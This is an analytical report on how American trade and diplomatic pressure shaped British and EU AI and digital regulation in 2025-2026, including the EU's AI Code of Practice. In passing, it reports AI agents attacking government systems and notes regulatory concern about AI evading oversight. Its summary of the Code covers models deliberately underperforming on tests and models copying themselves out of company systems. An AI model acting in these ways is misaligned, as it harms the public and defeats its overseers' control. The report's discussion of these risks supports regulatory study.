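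The memorandum was informal, and under its third section it would take effect alongside "substantive progress" on a wider trade agreement of May 2025, which had made Britain the first country to get some of Trump's new tariffs lowered in principle. In December the United States used that link to pause the technology deal. British officials confirmed the pause, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025). The Americans cited the third section and said they hoped to resume the deal, according to a statement in Xinhua's *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain* (2025). British officials complained that the Americans wanted trade concessions outside the technology partnership, the Washington Examiner reported in *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025).

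American officials had three main grievances, and they also raised rules on industrial goods.

The digital services tax takes 2% of the revenue that search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. It applies to companies with more than £500 million of such revenue worldwide and £25 million in Britain. It raises about £800 million a year. The chancellor had just confirmed in the November budget that the tax would stay, and City AM's *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move* connects that decision with the suspension.

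The Online Safety Act requires platforms to deal with illegal content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has been able to enforce those duties since March 2025, according to TechInformed.

Britain agreed in May to remove a 20% tariff on American beef within an existing quota. Ministers insisted that Britain had not lowered its food standards, and American officials continued to object to those standards.

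Ministers insisted publicly that they would not bargain away digital rules or the tax, and an official told City AM, "We'll stand our ground." In private they had been more flexible. During the spring talks the government had drawn up proposals to cut the American companies' share of the tax by spreading it over more firms, according to the Sylhet Mirror's *US puts £31bn tech ‘prosperity deal’ with Britain on ice*, though the tax did not change. Officials had also promised to review how the online safety rules were enforced.

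Washington was holding back cooperation on AI to get concessions on tax, platforms and food. None of the reported complaints concerned the institute or the testing of models, which shows that AI safety was not a high priority for American officials when they chose where to use their leverage in 2025. It doesn't show that the administration would have tolerated a British AI law, because there was no such law for it to attack.

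The talks restarted in February 2026 without agreement on the tax or online safety, and companies dropped some of the promised investments. *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026) reports that in August the administration renewed a threat of 100% tariffs over digital taxes and warned that it was "not a bluff". Britain said it was willing to discuss the tax. According to Politico, it meant replacing the tax once a global solution was in place, which could take years. In late October the tax remained in force and the technology deal was still unfinished.

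### The bill under Andy Burnham

By August 2026 Andy Burnham, also of Labour, had replaced Starmer as prime minister. Before taking office, Burnham had suggested that he would enforce rules on technology companies more firmly than Starmer and drop the "tech boosterism". Days before he took over, British diplomats assured Trump's officials that he would not target American technology firms, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026). Burnham and Trump disagreed over AI regulation at their first meeting in September, IBTimes UK's *Trump Hails Burnham as 'Natural Businessperson' and Says UK Is 'More Up'* (2026) reports.

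Calls for a law were growing at the same time. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had reportedly tried to attack government systems in Australia, Canada and the United States. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, still declined to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, because it lacked the power and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. Breese quotes a lawyer who thought this overstated the position. Copyright owners can sue a developer who uses their work without a licence, but that is different from a ban on training. A British ban would also not affect models trained in California.

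In October the government offered a partial substitute for the postponed AI bill. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) sets out plans to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals and utilities. The changes might cover AI that evades human oversight, as well as the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He also confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government", so the stalled technology deal had not ended cooperation on testing.

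The government then went further than its announcement. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, it tabled a clause that would give it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever the companies were based. If that clause, part of a cybersecurity bill, became law, Britain would have much of what the original AI bill was meant to provide.

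In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI and identified ten gaps. For example, there was no statutory power to get access to models, no mandatory incident reporting, and no power to stop a deployment. The committee praised the institute but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. It recommended several kinds of legislation, including a duty on developers to prevent harm.

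According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), ministers planned to seek common safeguards through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies before introducing a dedicated law at home. There is a reasonable case for this, since the most capable models come mainly from the United States and China. But a code that bound the leading American developers would probably need American consent, so the plan gives Washington close to a veto over when Britain acts.

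On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the frankest explanation yet, telling the BBC that the difficulty would be taking a legal step and then finding that Britain had "lost access to the frontier models". He opposed making independent tests before release a legal duty and said no single country could pass such a law (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*). He also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and expecting the risks to disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Officials also feared that the institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator.

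A cabinet minister said on the record that Britain's dependence on foreign models, most of them American, was a reason not to legislate. He did not mention any threat from Washington, and perhaps none was needed, since Britain would lose prompt access to the models whether the American government restricted exports or the companies launched elsewhere first.

Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He has the better argument on sales, since American companies still sell in the EU, which already imposes testing duties on the largest models, though Britain is a smaller market and has less leverage. Reynolds's worry is more justified for early access. A company earns nothing by lending an unreleased model to the institute, and a law could compel it to do so only for models it meant to offer in Britain.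 The company could respond by offering those models there later.

His position is harder to reconcile with the clause his government had tabled in October. The two are consistent only if ministers want a reserve power to test models when a company refuses, without a duty that applies to every release. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute that autumn as treading a delicate path between its access to developers and the louder calls for regulation. A reserve power would preserve that balance, because the institute would still ask companies for their models but would have a statute to fall back on.

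## The EU's liability proposal and its code for AI models in 2025

On 11 February 2025, the day Vance spoke in Paris, the European Commission announced plans to withdraw a proposed law on compensation for harm from AI. The timing is the main evidence that American pressure influenced this decision. The Commission then spent the spring and early summer finishing the AI Act's voluntary Code of Practice for makers of general-purpose models. American officials objected to the Code in writing, so their requests can be compared with the final text.

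### The liability directive

A person who sues over harm from an AI system usually has to prove that somebody was at fault and that the fault caused the harm. Both are difficult when the company holds the records and even experts struggle to explain the system's output. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* gives the example of a job applicant who suffers discrimination by AI. Under the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission had proposed in September 2022, a court could have ordered the company to disclose evidence about the system. If the applicant met certain conditions, such as showing that the company had broken a legal duty, the court would have presumed the causal link and left the company to disprove it. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive* describes both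 measures. They would have made some claims practical to bring, without guaranteeing compensation. The AI Act does little for such a claimant because it relies mainly on regulators and fines.

The Commission adopted its 2025 work programme on 11 February and presented it to the European Parliament the next day, according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. It listed the AI Liability Directive for withdrawal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" on the text. Datta and Hartmann (2025), in *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation*, reported that the Commission added the directive to the list in the final version of the programme. This suggests that the Commission decided late, which is the best evidence for a link to Vance's speech in Paris.

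Still, a speech given that morning is unlikely to have caused a decision the Commission adopted the same day. American officials could have lobbied against the directive earlier, but Vance did not mention it in Paris. The proposal had also made no significant progress since 2022, according to Euronews' *EU Commission to decide whether to scrap AI liability rules by August* (2025). Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says that American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but that the directive's prospects were already poor before the summit. The Commission dropped other stalled proposals in the same programme, including a long-awaited privacy regulation. Mondaq's *EU Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive* connects the withdrawals with the Commission's wider drive to simplify EU law.

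Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* recounts that the Commission sent the Parliament and the member states an updated version of the directive in July 2024. The Commission therefore still wanted the law seven months before withdrawing it, which complicates this account. In between, Trump won the American election and a new Commission took office with a programme of simplification, and the dates alone can't show how much each influenced the decision. Most likely, the deadlock made the directive easy to give up when the Commission wanted to look friendlier to business. Washington's hostility to regulation was at most an additional reason.

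### The American letter and the companies' lobbying

The AI Act leaves the details of its duties on systemic risk to the Code. Thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, wrote the Code for the Commission and took comments from about 1,000 participants. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the final version.

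In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU, the American embassy in Brussels for EU affairs, wrote to the Commission and several European governments that they should not adopt the Code in its current form. Bertuzzi and Whitford (2025), in *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*, were among the first to report the letter. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *How the US government wants to rewrite EU's code of practice*, the Americans asked the Commission to pause the AI Act, or at least to fix the Code's flaws. They wanted five changes:

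- more flexibility for companies
- less prescriptive requirements
- closer alignment with the AI Act
- stronger protection for trade secrets
- a clearer relationship between the Code and EU copyright law

US officials wrote that "several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act", according to *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition* (Haeck, 2025). They also used the Commission's own recent language to ask for a Code that would "better enable AI innovation". *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli) adds that the Americans called the Code excessively burdensome and offered their own technical experts to explain the objections. Neither report mentions a threat of tariffs or any other penalty.

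American companies had made much the same case for months. Heiber and Torres (2024) of the US Chamber of Commerce objected in December 2024, while Biden was still president, that the Code's first draft went beyond the AI Act, burdened American companies disproportionately and endangered their intellectual property. In February a Google executive complained about the guidelines on copyright and outside testing of models. The same month Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called the Code "unworkable and infeasible". He noted that the new administration was ready to defend American technology companies and added, "Obviously we're going to make sure that they understand what we experience." The officials' letter therefore looks more like government backing for the companies' existing objections than a separate American policy on model safety.

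The companies meanwhile kept working on the text. An EU official told Euronews (2025) that American firms were "very proactive" and that their attitude had not changed with the administration. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported a complaint from two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, that large technology companies had enjoyed "structural advantages" in the drafting. The trade association CCIA replied that model makers were only 5% of the participants. That figure is not very reassuring, because the drafters also held workshops specifically for model makers, and the Code would not be of much use without those companies' signatures.

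The Commission told reporters that it would not back down on implementing the code, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*. It then missed the 2 May deadline. Haeck blamed heavy American lobbying for the difficulty of finishing the code, while CCIA blamed months of debate over proposals that EU legislators had already rejected.

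### What the safety chapter requires

The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, in three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all makers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, applies to makers of models with systemic risk, which its drafters assumed would be only 5 to 15 companies. The full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

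A company that signs the Code first writes a framework that explains how it will test its models, what level of risk it would accept and who is responsible for the decision. It gives the AI Office an unredacted copy and reviews the framework at least once a year. Sixteen companies had made similar promises at the Seoul summit, but a company that signs the Code relies on its framework to show that it is obeying a binding law.

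The company must then evaluate every model for four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large groups or important decision-makers. The testers must bring out the model's full abilities, which means matching the skills of likely attackers and guarding against a model that deliberately does badly on a test. The drafters thought that at least 20 business days was appropriate for most of these tests.

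The company then compares the results with limits that it set in advance. For each of the four risks, it defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and leaves a safety margin. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must not proceed, and must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risk again. Each company, not the EU, chooses its tiers and justifies them to the AI Office, so the strictness of the limits depends on the company's judgement and the AI Office's willingness to challenge it.

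The security rules are meant to stop anyone from stealing the model. At a minimum, the company must plan for an attack by a hostile group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. It must also plan for insiders, including an AI model trying to copy itself out of the company's systems. A company is exempt if its model is less capable than one anybody can already download.

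Independent outside evaluators must also test the model before release, unless the model is no more dangerous than one the company has already assessed, or the company has searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. After release, a suitable number of outside researchers get free access for further testing, and the company may not normally delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) criticise the Code for asking for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. The chapter does give examples, such as access to the model's written reasoning and to a version with fewer safeguards, but the company can still argue that a particular test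 does not need them.

The company sends the AI Office a report on each model by the time of release, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. If something later goes wrong, the deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm:

| What the model contributed to | Deadline after the company learns of its involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
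| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

This paperwork is of little use unless someone competent reads it. In a statement published with the chapter, its drafters asked the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and cited Britain's AI Security Institute as an example of how a government can recruit technical experts.

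### How the drafts changed

Two of the best-known cuts came before the American letter. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published on 11 March, removed the second draft's performance indicators for measuring compliance and, by its own account, strengthened the reporting commitments instead. It also removed large-scale discrimination from the list of risks that companies had to manage.

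Lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act protested to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025). They wrote that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary", which they had never intended. Fortune (2025) reported that they worried the EU was weakening its rules under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration. The April letter cannot have caused changes made in March, but the political climate after Paris might have contributed to them.

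*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper filed in the German parliament's lobbying register, lists passages to be removed from the draft. Later changes to the code match some of these requests but not others.

| Subject | Third draft | Industry request | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety commitments | 16 | Simplify and merge | 10 |
| Near misses | Companies report them | Remove | No general duty to report them, but they can trigger a new risk assessment |
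| Early report on each model | Due four weeks after the company notifies the EU of the model | Remove | Removed |
| Tests in several languages | Expected | Limit to languages the company supports | Not mentioned |
| Outside testing before release | Required | Make optional | Required, with the two exceptions |
| Harmful manipulation | On the mandatory list | Take off the list | Still on the list |

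The first four changes match the American call for a less prescriptive Code, and the removal of near-miss reports also matches the complaint that the Code contained elements not found in the AI Act. These matches are weak evidence of American influence, because the reported objections are so general that almost any simplification would satisfy them, and the drafters had promised in March to keep simplifying the text. Merging 16 commitments into 10 does not necessarily weaken them. Dropping the early report, however, probably deprived the AI Office of information about a model's expected dangers well before release.

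External testing better shows how far the drafters gave way, because it was arguably the most contentious measure in the process, according to the think tank interface. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models* reported that the first draft included "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" and named the AI Office as a possible tester. The final wording is more lenient, and the second exception could become a loophole if qualified evaluators remain scarce. Even so, the drafters kept external testing as a general rule, although Google had publicly opposed it and the Act does not expressly require it.

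The final text is stronger than the third draft in two places. Companies must now consider risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination, when listing possible systemic risks, although they can still conclude that a given risk isn't systemic. They may also proceed only if they find the risk acceptable, whereas the third draft's main commitment on risk limits said only that the assessment would "inform the decision" to proceed. Neither change resembles anything the Americans had asked for, and the first addresses the European lawmakers' complaint.

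Tech Policy Press' *EU Rules for General-Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* judged that the Code had already been "substantially weakened from previous versions". That is fair as to the detail, but the basic sequence of testing, limits, outside checks and reports survived, as did all four mandatory risks. American pressure may have helped to trim the Code, but the cuts followed requests that companies had made first, and the administration did not get the pause it most wanted.

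### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists the companies that signed all three chapters, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Aleph Alpha from Germany and Cohere from Canada. The first list, in August 2025, had about 26 names. By September 2026, several small firms were gone and the list had 21 names, but every large developer that had signed in full remained. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

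The Act bound these companies whether or not they signed, but the Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that showed compliance another way. It also accepted that signatories would need time to implement some measures. Google signed with reservations. It wrote in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final version was closer to Europe's economic goals "than where it began", but that the Act and the Code still risked slowing the development and use of AI in Europe.

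Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. In a statement reported in The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, the company said it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the rules harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions an overreach. xAI must therefore prove by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Its choice is some evidence against the view that safety testing was the part American developers could not accept.

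Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," Kaplan said on 18 July, according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). He objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act, which was also the American officials' central complaint. Meta still had to obey the Act, but without the Code's easier route to compliance. Its refusal did not persuade the other leading American developers to stay out.

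### The calls for a pause

Many of the demands to delay the AI Act came from Europe. On 30 June, 33 European start-up founders and investors complained that companies could not comply with rules that did not yet exist in workable form. On 3 July, the chief executives of nearly 50 European companies, including Airbus, Lufthansa and Mercedes-Benz, asked for a two-year "clock-stop". In the passage Pinsent Masons quotes, they wanted it to cover both the high-risk rules and the duties for general-purpose models. Poland had also suggested a pause, and Virkkunen had been open to some form of delay, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*.

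The Commission refused. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said "There is no stop the clock" in a reply quoted in Lewis Silkin's *AI regulation update* (2025), and he also ruled out a grace period. Model makers' duties did begin on 2 August 2025 as planned, though the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. In November 2025, however, the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules, as requested.

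## Tariffs, trade deals and visa bans against EU digital rules, 2025 to spring 2026

The American letter of April 2025 about the Code of Practice threatened no penalty. But between February 2025 and May 2026 the US administration threatened or used tariffs, fees on European companies and visa bans, nearly all of them aimed at Europe's platform rules and digital services taxes. The EU did not repeal or rewrite either of its platform laws in that time, but it agreed to discuss the Digital Markets Act (DMA) with the Americans, and critics began to suspect that the Commission was being lenient in its enforcement.

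### The February 2025 memorandum

Trump set out the policy on 21 February 2025, ten days after Vance spoke in Paris. Under the White House's *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion and Unfair Fines* (2025), the administration would answer with tariffs or other measures when a foreign government imposed a discriminatory or disproportionate fine, tax or other burden on American companies. Trump gave his officials several tasks:

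- decide whether to renew the Section 301 cases on the digital services taxes of France, Austria, Italy, Spain, Turkey and Britain
- find out whether any EU or British measure pushed American companies to moderate content in ways that undermined free speech
- identify other foreign practices that hurt American companies' competitiveness
- set up a process for companies to report such practices

The memorandum was most specific about taxes and named no EU law. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) warned that the DMA and the Digital Services Act (DSA) would "face scrutiny". Neither document mentioned the AI Act, but the memorandum's wording was broad enough to include it. It covered any regulation that could "inhibit the growth or intended operation" of American companies, and any practice that put their intellectual property at risk. American companies were already complaining that the Code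 of Practice did the latter.

The EU defended the taxes much as France had, adding that Chinese and British companies paid them too, according to Energy Daily. The same report cited people close to the matter who said that in late 2024 von der Leyen had frozen plans to fine Apple under the DMA, for fear of damaging relations with Trump. If they were right, the prospect of American anger delayed the fine before Trump took office, but did not prevent it. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting how app developers direct customers to offers outside its App Store, and Meta €200 million for giving users too little choice over the use of their data.

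### Do the laws discriminate?

The DMA applies to "gatekeepers". A company normally becomes one if it runs a major service with 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU, and either has had annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion for three years or is worth at least €75 billion. It must follow a fixed list of duties and prohibitions. The Commission does not have to prove that the company dominates a market or that its conduct caused harm. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeat offences.

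*The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), by the Washington think tank ITIF, gives the fullest version of the American complaint. ITIF counts five of the seven gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act as American, along with 21 of the 23 services the law covers. The other two gatekeepers are ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and Booking.com, a travel site based in Amsterdam. Küsters (2026), in *Making Enforcement Negotiable*, counts six American gatekeepers, presumably because Booking.com has an American parent company.

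The count alone is weak evidence, since the largest platforms in Europe are mostly American. ITIF's better argument concerns how legislators chose the thresholds. Andreas Schwab, the German member who steered the law through the European Parliament, said that it should focus on "the top five" companies and should not include a European one merely to "appease the U.S." The thresholds also measure a company's size rather than its power in a particular market. ITIF suggests that Spotify and SAP may dominate their markets while staying outside the law. Britain's equivalent law requires the regulator to show entrenched market power first.

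The figures on cost are less reliable. ITIF cites an industry estimate that each American gatekeeper spends about $200 million a year on complying with the DMA, which would come to $1 billion for all five. Steptoe, a law firm, puts the annual cost of the DMA and DSA together at up to $50 billion, but it assumes that the companies spend 2% of their worldwide revenue on compliance. ITIF also points to $6.7 billion in EU fines on American technology companies in 2024, equal to nearly a fifth of the EU's tariff revenue. None of those fines were issued under the DMA, the law that ITIF wants Washington to challenge, because the Commission issued its first DMA fines in April 2025.

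The Commission usually replies, in the words of its spokesman Thomas Regnier, that its rules "apply equally and fairly to all companies operating in the EU". Jamieson Greer, Trump's Trade Representative, rejected this argument in remarks reproduced in *Jamieson Greer on Not Getting Fooled by Discriminatory EU Tech Regulations*, a post on a trade-law blog. He said that every European ambassador arrived with the same talking points and "we're not fooled". The rules applied to everyone, he said, but only above a certain size and only to business models that happened to match those of American companies.

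Greer's test for discrimination is unclear, according to the blog post. He might mean that any rule with an unequal effect on American companies is discriminatory. That would be a very broad standard, and other governments could use it against American environmental laws. Or he might mean that the DMA's design favours European competitors, which would take more evidence to show. Katherine Tai, Biden's Trade Representative, had made a similar distinction between a measure's effect and its intent.

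Schwab's remarks are some evidence of intent, which gives the American case some support. But the case lacks an example of a European company that does the same thing on the same scale and isn't regulated. Spotify and SAP are exempt because they have less revenue or fewer users than the law requires. The complaint therefore depends on whether size is a fair reason to regulate a platform, and governments can reasonably disagree about that.

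Greer objected to the DMA because it falls mostly on American companies. If that unequal effect were enough to condemn a law, it would also condemn the AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models, which also affect mainly those companies.

### The Turnberry agreement

The Commission tried to keep its digital laws out of the 2025 trade negotiations. Regnier said on 30 June that "the legislations will not be changed" and that the DMA and DSA were "not on the table" (Foo and Meijer (2025), in *EU tech rules not included in U.S. trade talks, EU Commission says*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the same of the AI Act in early July.

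The Americans raised the EU's digital rules anyway. On 12 July Trump announced a 30% tariff on EU goods from the start of August. Three people familiar with the talks told Euronews that American negotiators had proposed an advisory body to give companies regulated under the DMA a say in how the law worked. Two of the three thought the EU would never agree.

*In transatlantic trade talks, the EU must keep digital policy off the* (2025), by the European policy think tank CER, is one of the few accounts from that summer to count the AI Act among Trump's trade demands. CER wrote that Trump seemed to want Europe to give up digital services taxes and the DMA, and to water down the DSA and the AI Act. This was an outside reading of the American position.

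Trump and von der Leyen reached a deal in late July at Trump's golf resort in Turnberry, Scotland. The European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework on an agreement* (2025), dated 21 August, sets out the terms. The United States would cap its tariffs on most European goods at 15%, while the EU would abolish its tariffs on American industrial goods. The EU also said it intended to buy $750 billion of American energy by 2028. The German Marshall Fund (2025) pointed out that none of this was legally binding.

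The seventeenth of the statement's nineteen points deals with digital trade. It contains four promises:

- The two sides "commit to address unjustified digital trade barriers".
- The EU "confirms that it will not adopt or maintain network usage fees". These are charges that telecoms companies would collect from services such as YouTube for carrying their traffic.
- Neither side will impose "customs duties on electronic transmissions", such as downloads.
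- Both will support the World Trade Organization's existing moratorium on such duties and seek a permanent one.

Trump had brought up both network fees and duties on transmissions in the February memorandum, so the United States got something it had asked for. The EU gave up little, because European governments had debated a network fee for years without adopting one.

The first promise is harder to assess because the negotiators did not say which barriers were unjustified. In the joint statement, the EU promised extra flexibility in its carbon border charge and promised to propose changes to its law on companies' responsibility for their suppliers. The statement names both of those laws but not the DSA, the DMA, the AI Act or any digital tax, which suggests that European negotiators held their position on the text. But the vague wording gave the Americans a promise to cite whenever the Commission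 fined one of their companies. Greer admitted the difficulty in April 2026, when he said that the phrase "means something different to me" than it did to the Commission.

The agreement's AI provisions were mainly about European purchases. The EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, and planned to adopt security requirements like those of the United States to keep the technology from leaking to "destinations of concern".

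### After the deal

The truce on digital rules ended after about a week. On 4 August, before the two sides had published the joint statement, Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, signed a cable telling American diplomats in Europe to build opposition to the DSA. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Rubio orders US diplomats to launch lobbying blitz against Europe's tech law* (2025), the State Department accused the EU of "undue" restrictions on free expression and complained of the costs to American companies. Washington was most likely lobbying for what it had failed to get in the trade deal, as the headline of PYMNTS's *State Department Orders Diplomats to Press for Changes to DSA Left Out* (2025) suggests. The reported instructions concerned only the DSA.

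Later that month Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and regulations hurt American companies. The German Marshall Fund's *The EU's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act* quotes him as calling such measures "designed to harm, or discriminate against, American Technology". He again did not name the AI Act. The chip threat is still notable because the EU had just said it would spend $40 billion on American chips, and that promise to depend more on American hardware gave Washington something new to withhold.

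On 5 September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for favouring its own services in online advertising. The fine was the largest of four big fines on American companies that year. Trump responded by threatening a Section 301 case to cancel the penalties on American companies.

| Company | Month in 2025 | Fine | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | April | €500 million | DMA |
| Meta | April | €200 million | DMA |
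| Google | September | €2.95 billion | General competition law |
| X | December | €120 million | DSA |

Google's fine made up nearly four-fifths of the total, and it did not depend on the DMA or the DSA. Steptoe counts it as a DMA fine, which makes that year's DMA fines look about five times as large as they were. The distinction matters for Washington's demands because the Commission could still have fined Google the same amount if the EU had repealed both laws.

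### The steel offer

The Turnberry agreement left in place the 50% tariff that the United States had charged on European steel and aluminium since June 2025. In the joint statement, the two sides said only that they would consider working together against overcapacity, possibly with quotas that let in some metal at a lower tariff. European industry badly wanted relief, so it was an obvious thing for the United States to offer in exchange for concessions.

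Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Greer met EU trade ministers in Brussels on 24 November. That day, Lutnick told Bloomberg Television that Washington was talking to the Europeans about rolling back their technology rules and would offer "a cool steel and aluminum deal" in return, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick Says EU Must Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025). He was milder with reporters in Brussels, asking ministers to analyse their digital rules, "not to eliminate them, but to find a balanced approach" (De La Feld, *US administration presses EU for big-tech*, 2025). The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Lutnick meets with EU Leaders in Brussels* also uses the phrase "balanced approach".

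Lutnick was offering to lower a steel tariff imposed on national-security grounds, under Section 232, in exchange for more lenient regulation of search engines and app stores. The offer also put European interests in conflict. Steelmakers faced higher tariffs because the Commission refused to change its platform rules, which gave them a strong reason to complain to their governments.

Lutnick did not say exactly which rules he meant. Greer named the DMA "and similar regulations" and objected to their thresholds and to "quite aggressive" enforcement. He did not want European law to affect American companies' worldwide revenue. Neither man is reported to have asked for a change to the AI Act.

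The Commission had proposed changes to the AI Act and the EU's privacy law the week before. De La Feld thought the package already signaled goodwill toward American multinationals. But it did not bring the steel tariff reduction that European industry wanted, and Lutnick arrived a few days later with a larger request. Relief from the AI Act was evidently not enough, which is one of the better signs that the administration cared more about the platform rules.

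European officials refused to soften digital rules in exchange for lower steel tariffs. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said in Bloomberg's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025), "The European digital rulebook is not up for negotiation." She also called the offer blackmail. Virkkunen defended the DMA and DSA in her own meeting with the Americans. Corlin (2025), in *US to cut steel tariffs only if EU agrees to soften digital*, took this as a sign that the Commission would not weaken the two laws for the time being.

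Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, instead responded by listing what Europe had already delivered in 2025, including $200 billion of American energy purchases and €254 billion of investment in the United States. He argued that the EU had earned lower steel tariffs under the existing deal and owed nothing more. Three weeks later he said more bluntly, in Bloomberg's *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc’s Tech Rules* (2025), "We are going to protect our tech sovereignty."

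### Threats against companies and people

In early December the Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. The Commission found that X had misled users with blue check marks that anyone could buy, kept inadequate public records of its advertising, and obstructed researchers' access to public data. American officials treated the fine as censorship, although it did not punish X for leaving any particular post online.

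On 16 December Greer's office accused the EU and some of its members of "discriminatory and harassing lawsuits, taxes, fines, and directives" against American service companies. It said that if this continued, it would use "every tool at its disposal", including fees and restrictions on European services in the United States. The companies it named as examples included DHL, Siemens, SAP, Spotify and Mistral AI (Smith, *The Trump administration says it could go after Spotify if Europe doesn’t*, 2025). A Section 301 case was one option under consideration, according to Bloomberg's *US Trade Wars Look Set to Ensnare Services Economy* (2025).

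Services made sense as a target because much of the dispute was about services. But the United States sells far more digital services to Europe than it buys (ITIF puts the 2022 surplus at $104 billion), so it would have more to lose if both sides started charging each other fees.

The passages that Smith and ITIF quote do not name the AI Act or any other specific law. The threat involved AI only through Mistral, the French model developer, which might have faced retaliation in the American market for the Commission's treatment of Apple or X. Greer had not carried out the threat by May 2026, but he repeated it in April, saying that if American companies could not operate freely in Europe, "then we will control European service providers in the United States".

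The visa bans did take effect. Rubio (2025) set out the policy in May in *Announcement of a Visa Restriction Policy Targeting Foreign Nationals Who Censor Americans*, complaining of foreign officials who took "flagrant censorship actions" against American companies and citizens. On 23 December the State Department applied it to five people. The best known was Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner whose 2024 warning to Musk had led Vance to link NATO with free speech. The other four ran organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation.

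The State Department accused the five of organised efforts to "coerce American platforms to censor, demonetize, and suppress American viewpoints they oppose", as quoted by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The department relied on the foreign-policy clause of the Immigration and Nationality Act. Breton had also been the commissioner in charge of the AI Act while the EU negotiated it, but the department gave the policing of speech on platforms as its reason for the ban.

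Breton had left the Commission more than a year earlier, so barring him could not change any pending decision. The bans may have been meant as a warning to serving officials, who might later want to work in or travel to the United States. It is almost impossible to know whether any of them became more cautious. Steptoe thought the bans had strengthened a belief in Europe that Washington was ready for a fight over technology. That belief would tend to make concessions harder for European politicians to defend.

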